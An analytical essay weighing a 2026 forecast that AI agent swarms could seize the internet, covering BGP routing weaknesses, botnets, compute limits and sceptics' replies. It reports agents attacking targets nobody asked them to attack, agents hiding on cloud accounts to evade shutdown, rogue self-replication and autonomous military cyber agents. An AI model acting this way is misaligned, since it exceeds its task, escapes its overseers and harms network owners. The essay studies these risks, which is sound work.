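# Old weaknesses in the internet and the risk of takeover by AI agents

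## How the internet is held together, and what seizing part of it would mean

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. Security specialists disputed this within days. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security firm Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched".

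An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools without a person approving each step. A swarm is many such agents working at once and sharing information. A botnet, an older term, is a group of hijacked devices controlled remotely, often cheap ones such as cameras and home routers. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, explained Amodei's botnet to Associated Press readers as a network of AI bots linked by malware, which conflates a swarm with a botnet. In an ordinary botnet, the bots are the hijacked devices, and they run no AI. Whether AI agents could run on the devices they seize, or would only send them commands from elsewhere, matters a good deal to the dispute.

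### Tens of thousands of networks, one routing protocol

Nobody runs the internet as a whole. It consists of separately run networks, including those of home broadband companies, mobile carriers, cloud providers, businesses and utilities. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) gives a figure of about 74,000 networks. In *BGP in 2025*, Huston (2026) counted about 77,900 in January 2026 among networks using IPv4, the older form of internet address. The ISP Column (2025) lists 83,739 network numbers in the routing table on one day in May 2025. The counts differ with the date and the method. Most of these networks sit at the edge, and only about 11,400 of the 77,900 carry traffic for other networks.

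The Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, joins these networks. APNIC's *BGP in review for 2025* (2026), from the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes it as the way operators announce their own addresses and learn which addresses other operators announce. A router at the border of one network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can reach and the networks along the way. Each neighbouring router compares the new path with those it has stored. If the new path is better, the router adopts it and announces it to its own neighbours, naming itself as the next hop. If a path disappears, the router switches to the next best one it has stored or, if it has none, announces that to its neighbours.

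A change can spread across the world this way in moments. Huston points out that there is no authoritative view of the routing table, because every network sees a slightly different one. Each operator also decides which routes are better, usually favoring those from paying customers or those with shorter paths. But all operators prefer a route to a small block of addresses over a route to the larger block that contains it, and this preference causes a lot of trouble.

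According to the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, BGP's original design gives a router no way to confirm that a distant network has the right to announce a given block of addresses, that a neighbour's message is genuine, or that an announcement respects the business terms between the networks involved. Engineers have raised these concerns for more than 25 years. A false announcement that draws traffic meant for another network, by accident or on purpose, is called a route hijack. A system of signed records called RPKI now lets operators check who may announce which block, but in 2024 its use was still patchy, and noticeably lower in North America than in Europe.

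### Why old weaknesses stay in use

BGP is hard to improve partly because tens of thousands of organisations run it at the same time, and it has to keep working while they change it. Routers with an improvement must work alongside routers that lack it, possibly for decades.

Progress is also slow because an operator who secures its routing spends its own money and staff time, while much of the benefit goes to other people whose traffic is no longer misrouted. The tools were already on sale, but the White House Office of the National Cyber Director lists this mismatch among the reasons for slow progress, along with other nontechnical obstacles: managers who do not understand the risk, engineers with other priorities, and contract difficulties with the address registries.

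The same mismatch explains why so many devices keep their default credentials, the user name and password set at the factory, which owners often never change. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？*, from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026), describes the typical case, in which someone installs a camera or router, leaves it running in a corner and forgets about it. If a stranger then takes it over, the camera may go on filming and the router may go on routing. The owner pays for the electricity and the connection, but the victim is a website the owner has never visited, so little of the harm falls on the buyer or the manufacturer.

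Old equipment creates the same problem more slowly. An end-of-support device no longer gets security fixes from its maker. This is worse than being behind on updates, because the owner has no fix to install and can only replace the device. A fact sheet published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, and co-issued by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that state-backed attackers use such devices at the edge of networks to get in and stay in.

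In February 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to list their edge equipment, such as firewalls and routers, and replace any that manufacturers no longer support (WaterISAC, *CISA Releases BOD 26-02*, 2026). They have 12 to 18 months to do it, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security* describes the aim as reducing "technical debt", the problems that build up when an organisation puts off replacing things.

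So a government that can order its own departments to act still gives them more time than Amodei's whole forecast covers. The order does not bind private hospitals or small manufacturers, and Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch software and build defences. This is a reason to expect most of the weak equipment of 2026 to still be in use in 2027, but it is little help in judging how much an attacker could do with it.

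### Traffic, devices and computing power

"Seizing part of the internet" can mean taking control of quite different network resources, and people arguing about AI takeover often switch from one meaning to another.

A route hijack diverts data bound for one network to another, whose operator can drop it, delay it or try to exploit it. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director lists cryptocurrency theft and the spreading of malware among the ways attackers have used hijacked traffic. The hijack does not give the hijacker control of the computers at either end, and it lasts only as long as other networks accept the false route.

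An intruder who breaks into a camera or home router can run small programs on it and use its internet connection. One camera is of little use to an attacker, but several hundred thousand sending data to the same target at once can knock a website offline, which is called a distributed denial-of-service attack. A group of hijacked devices under common control is called a botnet. In March 2026, according to 字母榜, the US Justice Department acted with German and Canadian authorities against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators had sold access to other criminals and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks. Some botnets grow through a worm, which is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, but a worm can also spread widely without giving anyone control of the machines it reaches.

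A camera cannot run a large AI model. To run one, an attacker needs servers with specialised AI chips and a lot of memory, and these servers are scarce and expensive. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the most capable models need massive data centres just to run. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs its owner little to maintain, while a swarm continually needs models and computing power.

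These objections are strong if the AI agents have to copy themselves onto whatever they seize, because millions of cameras would then be no use to them. The objections are weaker if the agents run on a modest number of rented or stolen servers and only send commands to the cameras. In that case, the shortage of AI chips limits the number of agents but not the number of devices they control. People have run botnets from a handful of control servers for years. Amodei's sentence about a persistent botnet is consistent with either kind of takeover.

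### What would count as a takeover

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, told Sabin that "the more useful question is what 'take over' means operationally". Amodei does not say how many devices a takeover would involve or how long it would last. A workable definition is lasting control of a large share of the internet's devices or traffic. This excludes even widespread outages if nobody gains control, such as the one in 2024 when a faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. It also excludes a break-in at a single company, even a deep one.

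There is no agreed threshold for "large", but the routing table gives a rough sense of scale. Huston puts the total of announced IPv4 addresses at about 3.1 billion, so the 3 million devices in the four botnets of March 2026 equal about one for every thousand addresses. The comparison is crude, because many devices can share one address and many addresses have no device behind them. Capturing any one network would not give control of the rest. The largest announcer in Huston's data, a US Department of Defense network, accounts for about 7% of the addresses, and Amazon's main network for about 5%. But a network's share of addresses is an imperfect guide to its importance. The 2024 outage showed how many organisations can depend on one supplier.

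Five measurements make it possible to compare cases as different as a misrouted website and a hijacked camera:

- The skill it took. At the bottom is operator error, where nobody intended anything. Then come the amateur, who uses tools other people made; the professional, who can find or build a way in; and the state team, with a government's money and patience. The relevant figure is the least skill that would have sufficed. If an intelligence service gets in with a factory password, that is still amateur work.
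- The degree of autonomy. In a directed attack people choose the steps. In a launched attack people start it and software carries on, as with most worms. In a self-started attack no person asked for the attack at all.
- The amount seized, and of which resource. Published totals for botnets need care, because they may count every device ever infected and not the number obeying orders on a given day.
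- The time held.
- What ended it, which might be a software fix, a police operation, a filter on someone else's router, or a phone call.

People will probably argue over the word "self-started". In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei says they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, but sceptics quoted by Ortutay respond that they were carrying out instructions from people. Both can be true, because people set the task and the attack was the agents' own way of pursuing it. That is enough to call the attack self-started, even if the software had no agenda of its own.

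### A two-hour accident in 2019

An incident on the morning of 24 June 2019 shows how these measurements work on a case with no attacker. DQE Communications, a small internet provider in Pennsylvania, was using a "BGP optimizer", a product that splits blocks of addresses into smaller ones so that an operator can steer traffic within its own network. DQE should have kept the smaller blocks inside its network, but it announced them to a customer, Allegheny Technologies. Allegheny announced them to Verizon, one of the largest carriers in the world, and Verizon announced them to everyone else. Engineers call this a route leak, which *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) defines in plain terms as a network telling the wider internet to send it traffic that it is not supposed to forward.

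Routers choose the more specific route, so those in many countries now preferred a path through two small networks in Pennsylvania. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* compared this to a navigation app sending an entire freeway down a neighbourhood street. Cloudflare, which delivers content for many websites, lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point. In *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, Levy (2019) timed the leak of Cloudflare's routes at just over two hours and cited a count of about 2,400 affected networks. The leak harmed Cloudflare, and its posts criticise Verizon harshly, but Levy worked from public routing archives that anyone can check.

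On the skill scale, this was operator error. The autonomy scale barely applies, because software created the bad routes but nobody was attacking anyone. The routes drew an enormous amount of traffic, and nobody gained from it. The Internet Society's *BGP super-blunder* reports that DQE and Allegheny could not handle the load and the traffic was lost. Cloudflare's engineers ended the incident by phoning DQE, where someone helped them stop the announcements. More than eight hours after the incident, Verizon had still not replied to Cloudflare.

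The leak also did not reach everywhere. AT&T, NTT and Telia, three carriers comparable to Verizon, kept the bad routes out with a simple filter that rejects any route that arrives from one of the largest carriers and has already passed through another. Levy found no disturbance in AT&T's traffic. Each carrier chooses which checks to run, so Verizon could skip them, but its competitors could still apply them without its cooperation.

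In January 2026, according to Herdes and Strickx, an error in Cloudflare's automation software caused a router in Miami to announce other networks' routes. Firewall filters discarded the misdirected traffic, up to about 12 gigabits per second, and an operator manually reversed the change after 25 minutes. The staff who had caused the problem noticed it themselves, so nobody had to track down a contact at another network.

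Accidents like these show that disturbing the internet can take very little skill. They are weaker evidence of how long a deliberate hijacker could hold on to traffic, because DQE had no use for the traffic it received, lacked the capacity to carry it, and had every reason to respond when contacted about the problem.

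## The case that AI agents could soon take over much of the internet

Amodei gave the botnet a single sentence, in an essay about why AI companies should slow down. Together with the lines around it, the sentence rests on three premises:

- In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, that nobody had asked it to attack.
- AI has advanced much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems are getting better at building their successors.
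- A future swarm could be more capable than OpenAI's and about as misaligned, meaning that it would pursue goals its developers never intended.

Amodei uses these to forecast that such a swarm might be able to seize the internet within 6 to 12 months, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, dates the essay to 12 September 2026, so the window runs from March to September 2027. Franzen's summary says the swarm would seize computers "within half a year", which treats Amodei's minimum of 6 months as a maximum.

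Amodei's wording is more careful than most of the coverage. He calls the forecast "my worry", and it concerns what a capable and misaligned swarm could do. He does not say that one will exist, and he gives no probability. These qualifications also make the forecast hard to refute. If September 2027 passes without a takeover, he could reply that the models had the ability but their developers had trained or contained them well enough. A trial on a closed test network would provide better evidence.

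### What Amodei supports and what he leaves open

The attack itself is the best-supported premise. Amodei links to an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Sabin points out that OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test before release, with their safety classifiers (filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks) turned off. The attack is therefore limited evidence about products on sale. This matters less to Amodei's argument, because a swarm could also come from inside a laboratory, where developers run unreleased models with their classifiers off.

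Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of the test environment was extremely lax. This is a fair objection to the word "rogue", but it only partly answers Amodei. If training rewarded the conduct that led to the attack, a more capable model trained the same way would probably do the same. A laboratory can also fix lax security without solving misalignment.

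Amodei bases the claim that progress has sped up on accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. Both companies can see models they have not released, which makes their accounts useful but hard for anyone else to check.

The premise that misalignment will stay about the same is more open to question, and Amodei gives reasons to doubt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. His September forecast is best read as describing what happens if capability grows and these safeguards do not improve.

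The largest gap in the argument is the step from "more capable" to "the entire internet". In the passage containing the forecast, Amodei does not explain how the agents would get into so many machines, where they would run, or why the owners and the police could not remove them. He also does not show how he arrived at 6 to 12 months or at hundreds of billions of dollars. Sabin also found few specifics, and thought Amodei had extrapolated from the evaluations of OpenAI's agents by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Others have tried to fill parts of this gap, some well before September 2026.

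### Ways in that no update would close

A swarm that found unknown flaws in software could seize well-maintained devices as well as the many that still have factory passwords or lack security fixes. The software's maker can't fix such a flaw until someone reports it, so even owners who install every update are exposed. An attacker also has to find the flaw only once, because every copy of the program has it.

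In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding such flaws. Selected companies could use it to scan and repair their own software. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) accepted that the ability was real but argued that it was not unique. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already generally available, was comparably capable, and the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. If that is right, withholding one model delays attackers very little.

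The ability also helps defenders. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them. Schneier expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, once developers routinely use AI to check all software as they write it. In the short run he expects more danger, because many systems cannot be updated, many owners do not install updates, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing it.

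Amodei's window falls within that dangerous period. But Schneier predicts ransomware, espionage and sabotage in times of hostility, by many attackers with different aims. He does not predict that one of them will come to control everything. An attacker can use an unknown flaw to get into a machine, but staying there after the maker issues a fix is a separate problem.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei treated these dangers separately. He described Mythos as proof that AI models were now strategically important tools, and wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". The September forecast combines the two dangers, since the swarm would have both the skill to break in and its own reasons to do so.

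Sabin reports several developments that make the combination easier to imagine. Researchers at a company called Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, read private messages and spread to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking anything. People directed the work, and the worm took over accounts rather than devices. In September 2026, researchers at Google and Anthropic described state-backed and criminal hackers using swarms of agents to automate their attacks. Some of the attackers Anthropic observed had switched to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards, so no company can cut them off.

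Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security firm Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. This is probably the best reply to the objection that the internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, because those networks buy much of their software from the same suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, a software company, added that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could do real harm. However, Nelson was talking about "meaningful disruption" and Madduluri about billions of dollars in damage, both of which could happen without a takeover.

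### Agents that nobody can switch off

To persist, a botnet must survive attempts to remove it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, explained to Ortutay how AI agents might do this. An agent willing to bend rules to reach its goal could find a way to run on a cloud provider's computers instead of its developer's. It would either pay for the service itself or run without the knowledge of the people paying. The developer could then no longer stop the agent by shutting down the developer's own machines. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said. He added that the agent could then spread by hacking more hardware or by acquiring money, such as Bitcoin.

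The argument depends on whether the model itself has moved or only the software that calls it. If an agent rents a server but still sends its questions to a model at OpenAI, OpenAI can cut it off at any time. To be free of its developer, the agent needs a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a person or an AI would have to steal those of the most capable closed models. Aguirre shows how a developer could lose the ability to shut an agent down, which is worrying, but whoever owns the hardware could still switch off even a fully independent copy after noticing it.

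METR had already examined a similar scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It considered whether AI agents outside human control could acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown, and it saw no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. This was only an analysis of how it might happen, and the absence of a decisive barrier doesn't show that agents can get past all the ordinary ones. But it is a reason to doubt the common assumption that rogue agents would inevitably stay few in number.

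John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist who considers a takeover unlikely anytime soon, agrees with part of this. He told Ortutay that if models could copy themselves onto other systems, "things can get really out of hand", because people would shut down one copy while others appeared in countries they could not reach. He disagrees with Aguirre about hardware. He thinks so few data centres could run the most capable models that the copies would have almost nowhere to spread. Evidence about how much computing power a dangerous agent needs, and how easily it could get it, would therefore affect both their views.

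### Why a government might build one

Amodei's swarm escapes from a company by accident, but in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe a government building the agents as a weapon and then losing control of them. Such an agent would plan and carry out attacks with no human involvement. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, but they argued that most of the parts existed. Lockheed Martin's standard model divides a cyberattack into seven stages, and they found AI tools that could handle the first six with little or no help. The weak points were the last stage, in which the attacker decides what to do with its access, and getting all the tools to work together reliably.

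Dubber and Lazar expect governments to want such weapons for two reasons. Threatening to cut off another country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful means of coercion. An autonomous agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates even if an enemy has killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. That would appeal especially to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar fear that competition would push governments to field these agents before testing them properly. A dead hand may also be impossible to recall, because it is meant to work without contact with its commanders. Ordinary malicious software has already spread further than its makers seem to have wanted. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iranian nuclear equipment, infected computers in several other countries.

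A physical autonomous weapon eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar argue that software has no such limit, and that an agent able to copy itself across many countries would survive the loss of any one data centre. It could also divide a model between machines and keep spare copies of the parts. Defenders could then never be certain that they had removed all of it. This argument underrates the agent's need for computing power, which somebody has to supply for as long as it runs. They concede that a model spread over distant machines would suffer from delays, limited bandwidth and the difficulty of keeping its parts synchronised, but they treat these as engineering problems that well-funded governments could solve.

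Dubber and Lazar also respond to three objections:

- Autonomous agents may be too fragile to work without supervision. They reply that computer networks follow well-specified rules, which makes them easier for software to deal with than a battlefield. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt.
- Large models may be too conspicuous to copy around unnoticed. They point to several past data breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left organisations without timely detection.
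- Governments could agree to ban such weapons. They doubt that anyone could verify a ban, and note that hacking tools from the US National Security Agency spread quickly among criminals after a group called the Shadow Brokers published them.

The reply about bans is the most convincing. The worms are good evidence that crude software can do enormous damage, but not that it can take control. The data breaches show that a large transfer can go unnoticed, but a running AI model would be harder to overlook, because it occupies expensive chips hour after hour and their owner usually wants them for something else.

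The paper's conclusion also differs from Amodei's. In its scenario, agents stay hidden, act only now and then, and threaten power, water and fuel supplies. Such agents could be extremely hard to eradicate even if they controlled only a tiny fraction of the internet's devices. The paper therefore supports the word "persistent" in Amodei's forecast much better than the word "entire".

### Whether a year is long enough

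Amodei's date of 2027 is harder to defend than his general concern. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar expected a widely dispersed agent to lag existing capabilities by "a few years", and thought such an agent especially likely if well-resourced governments pursued one. Their forecast is compatible with 2027 but doesn't specifically support it.

METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, those tasks would become roughly two to three times longer over the forecast's 6 to 12 months. Amodei can be right about the date only if the agents of September 2026 were already close to being able to hold a vast botnet, or if progress has become much faster than the older trend. He believes progress has sped up that much, and as head of a leading laboratory he is in a good position to know.

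Even so, task length is an imperfect guide. An agent that fails half the time can still be dangerous if it can easily try again, as it often can when looking for software flaws. Staying hidden requires more reliability, because one mistake may alert the defenders. Faster progress on software tasks would let agents break into systems sooner, but it might do much less to help them stay there undetected.

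### Anthropic's stake in the warning

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei is not neutral. Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the essay, and Karpf argues that all his proposals would benefit the company. For example, the plan to place outside evaluators inside each company would oblige competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic had already chosen. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

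This is a good reason not to let Amodei design the rules, which is Karpf's main point. It has little bearing on whether a swarm could hold a botnet, because a company can profit from a warning that is true. People without shares to sell have also made related arguments, including Dubber and Lazar, academics at the Australian National University whose paper came out the year before Amodei's forecast. Others in the debate have interests too. Madduluri and Nelson work for companies that sell security products and may gain from alarm, while the specialists who call the swarm far-fetched also have products and reputations to protect.

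Anthropic's interest matters most for claims that rest only on Amodei's word, mainly the date. Schneier voiced a similar suspicion about Mythos in May, suggesting that hinting at a model's powers without proving them was a good way to raise a company's valuation. He still accepted that AI had become very good at finding flaws, because a government institute and another company had obtained comparable results. Amodei's statement about the botnet came with no result that outsiders could try to reproduce.

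## The case that the internet is too large, varied and well defended to be taken over

Greg Notch of Expel rejects the forecast because Amodei never shows how it would come true. He told Sabin that anyone can invent "an endless amount of science-fiction plots" if they don't have to state their assumptions or explain how the concept becomes reality. Other sceptics point to particular steps they expect to fail. Some of their reasons concern the way the internet is built, which will hardly change by 2027. Other reasons depend on the cost and hardware requirements of AI models, which could change within Amodei's forecast period.

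### The missing steps

Notch's objection is persuasive because a takeover would require many things to go right. The agents would have to escape from their developer, find computers to run on, break into many kinds of device, avoid notice and survive the clean-up. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, all five would succeed about 3% of the time. It is easy to overlook how many steps must succeed when a forecast describes only the beginning and the end.

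The calculation is only an illustration, and it probably exaggerates the difficulty, because an agent skilled enough for one step is more likely to manage the next, and a swarm can retry a step that fails. Notch gives a good reason not to be confident in the forecast just because Amodei made it, but the lack of a supporting argument doesn't show that the forecast is false.

Amodei may also have left the steps out because a detailed account of how to seize millions of devices would help anyone who wanted to do it. But he could have offered evidence without describing a method, as Anthropic did when it announced how many software flaws Mythos had found. Notch's objection is about how to argue for a forecast, so it will still apply to more capable models unless somebody also publishes evidence of what they can do.

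Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, also disputes the beginning of the story. He told Ortutay that the break-in at Hugging Face was an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, though his judgment is critical of the company. Both explanations can be partly right. Lax security helps to explain how the agents reached the internet, but by OpenAI's account they then used stolen credentials to break into another company's servers, which took some ability. If negligence was the main cause, the incident is weaker evidence of how agents would fare against careful defenders.

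### Who pays for the computing power

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute argues that a swarm's running costs give defenders a way to restrain it. An attacker who uses a commercial model depends on a company that can monitor the activity and cut it off, while one who downloads an open-weight model avoids that oversight but still has to pay for computing power. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee told Sabin.

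Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, and the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his own website, Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, estimates the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, or about $8,000 to $42,000 per success. He points out that a criminal could easily hire several people for that money.

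Such prices would deter a criminal gang much more than a government. At the upper figure, one success for each of the 77,900 networks in Huston's count would cost about $3.3 billion. Breaking into them all would really cost far more, because most real networks have defences and many are much larger than the test network. But a large state could afford even several times that sum, and Dubber and Lazar expect states to be the ones building such weapons.

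The attacker also may not be the one who pays, as in Aguirre's example of an agent hidden on someone else's cloud account. In Amodei's scenario, the swarm begins as an AI company's own agents, running on chips the company has already bought or rented. The company then has strong control over the swarm because it can switch off the machines, but only if its staff notice in time that something is wrong.

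The cost of running models also constrains the agents less if they only send commands to the devices they seize. The swarm would then need the models mainly to find new ways in or respond to defenders, so high costs would slow its growth and repairs more than its everyday operation.

Running an AI model will always cost something, so the constraint Lee describes will not disappear entirely. How much it restrains an attacker depends on the price of computing power and how carefully the companies that rent it out check their customers, both of which can change within a year.

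### Where the models could run

John Thickstun of Cornell told Ortutay that a takeover would seem more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. But he said the idea was "completely unrealistic" while "the current smart versions" needed massive data centres.

METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication is roughly the kind of theoretical evidence Thickstun asked for, but it does not address his stronger point, which is about hardware.

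Agents in one data centre can command devices on every continent, so a shortage of suitable sites does little to limit a swarm's reach. It does more to limit how long the swarm could last, because defenders would have few places to search and the owners of the chips would want them back. Thickstun's argument is therefore stronger against the "persistent" part of Amodei's forecast than against the "entire internet" part.

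The words "current" and "smart" also matter, because agents that need the strongest models for every part of the work have few places to hide. They have many more if a smaller model is good enough to keep a botnet running. Aisle's results in finding flaws with smaller, cheaper models suggest that some of the work does not require the best model, though finding flaws is only one part of holding a botnet.

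This argument could go out of date faster than the sceptics' others because it rests entirely on how much hardware a sufficiently capable model needs, which developers are constantly trying to reduce. But researchers can measure that requirement, so the argument is easier to settle than most of the dispute.

### Fast attacks are old, and so are the defences

Hutchins wrote before Amodei's essay appeared. He was arguing against security companies that tell customers AI now lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. He rejects both claims, and his reasons are also relevant to Amodei's forecast.

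Hutchins first points to the history of fast-spreading malware. In 1988 a Cornell student released the Morris worm, which infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within 10 minutes it had reached almost every vulnerable computer. Emotet, which forged emails from its victims to people they knew, had infected 1.6 million systems by the time police took it down in January 2021. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins writes on MalwareTech that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a simple "hello".

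This is a good answer to anyone who thinks speed is the new danger. It is less reassuring about AI agents in general, because they differ from worms in their ability to change methods, not in their speed. A worm repeats the same few tricks everywhere, so a single fix can stop it. A slower attacker that tried something else after each fix might last much longer. Hutchins replies that AI only automates well-documented techniques, and that the new flaws it finds are variations on mistakes researchers have studied for some 50 years. That may be true, but an attacker that can switch among familiar techniques is harder to remove than one that has only one.

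In most serious attacks, people still work largely by hand to spread from the first office computer they break into. They have to find a way to more powerful accounts and from there to the rest of the company's network. The security firm CrowdStrike measures how long intruders take to complete the first step, getting from the first machine to another one or to higher privileges. This "breakout time" averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest was 27 seconds.

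Hutchins accepts those figures but doubts that AI explains them, because breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. He is therefore an exception to Sabin's statement that "everyone agrees" AI is making cyberattacks faster. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply from another security blog, accuses him of using evidence selectively. He treats CrowdStrike's breakout times as solid but dismisses its figure of an 89% increase in attacks by adversaries using AI, which comes from the same company's data. The criticism is fair, but it weakens his case only a little, because an 89% increase from a small base would still leave such attacks rare.

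Hutchins's second reason is that the remedies already exist. Companies can store passwords where an intruder on the machine cannot read them and give every computer a different administrator password. They can stop office computers from connecting to one another unnecessarily, and set their security software to cut off a machine as soon as it triggers certain alarms. None of these measures requires AI. The preventive ones work however fast the attacker is, because they leave nothing useful to steal on the first machine. Hutchins adds that even an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw must then take further steps on a network the defender controls, and the defender can detect them.

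flyingpenguin agrees with him about all this. Yagub Rahimov, an AI security expert, sounds more worried in Sinkewicz (2026), in *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*. He expects defences led by people to struggle against coordinated swarms, though he sees no need to panic. The two men are closer than they seem. Hutchins also thinks human response is too slow, since many companies take days to get from an alarm to action. He draws a different conclusion from it, which is that companies should rely less on responding at all. He even thinks AI defenders have a much harder job than AI attackers, because an attacker needs only one path to its goal, while a defender has to sort through false alarms, work out what the intruder has taken and keep the business running.

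The weakness in this argument is that defences can be available without being in place. Hutchins says companies are losing to human attackers today, often because they buy security products and leave the underlying network unchanged. His advice is also meant for organisations with technical staff. Nobody is there to divide up the network or respond to alarms for a shop's camera or a home router, and devices like these make up most of the botnets described so far. Hutchins also says a new server on the internet would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day, some from WannaCry, which is still spreading years after he disabled its ransomware.

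His argument gives a well-run bank good reason to feel safer, but it applies much less to the millions of devices that nobody looks after. The principle behind it should hold up well, because even a very intelligent attacker can't steal a password that doesn't exist. However, the evidence so far suggests that too few organisations act on it.

### How quickly a sceptical argument can expire

In late 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to automate attacks. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, outside researchers had found that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and did not automate attacks much better than tools that had existed for decades. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here".

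Beaumont's remark still holds up fairly well, and Hutchins makes much the same point. The claim about multi-step tasks has not held up well. In the AI Security Institute's test, taking over the whole network required 32 steps. Within months of the researchers' comments, Mythos Preview had sometimes completed all 32, and it completed 22 on average.

Hutchins finds this result reassuring because the best available model usually failed, even though the network was deliberately vulnerable, with no security software and no one defending it. That is a reasonable reading of what the model could do in spring 2026. But he also reports that its success rate was still rising when the testers reached their spending limit, so a larger budget might have produced more successes. The test also took place almost a year before Amodei's window opens, so the model's failures can't settle what a 2027 model will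 do.

### Variety, and the suppliers that everyone shares

The argument that the internet is too varied to be taken over depends least on the state of AI. Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that even for AI agents, taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and expensive because it runs across so many different networks and technologies. A method that works on one manufacturer's router may fail on another's, and an intruder who controls one network often has to start again at the next.

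This argument is strong when the attacker is a worm with a few fixed methods, though the Morris worm reached a tenth of the much smaller internet of 1988. A swarm of AI agents could study many kinds of system at once. Variety would increase the work, but AI could make that work easier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask Mythos to look for a serious flaw overnight and find a working attack in the morning. BBC Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* reports Anthropic's claim that the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

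Each flaw affects particular software, so these results do not amount to a way into every system. An attacker who exploits a browser flaw must still do much more to gain lasting control of the device. The Council on Foreign Relations says that 99% of the thousands of flaws were still undefended when Anthropic announced them on 7 April 2026. Software makers had had little time to respond by then, so the figure is poor evidence of how many flaws remained undefended months later.

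The internet's variety also hinders defenders. No single authority can order every network to remove an intruder. According to 字母榜, even the action against four botnets in March 2026 needed police from three countries.

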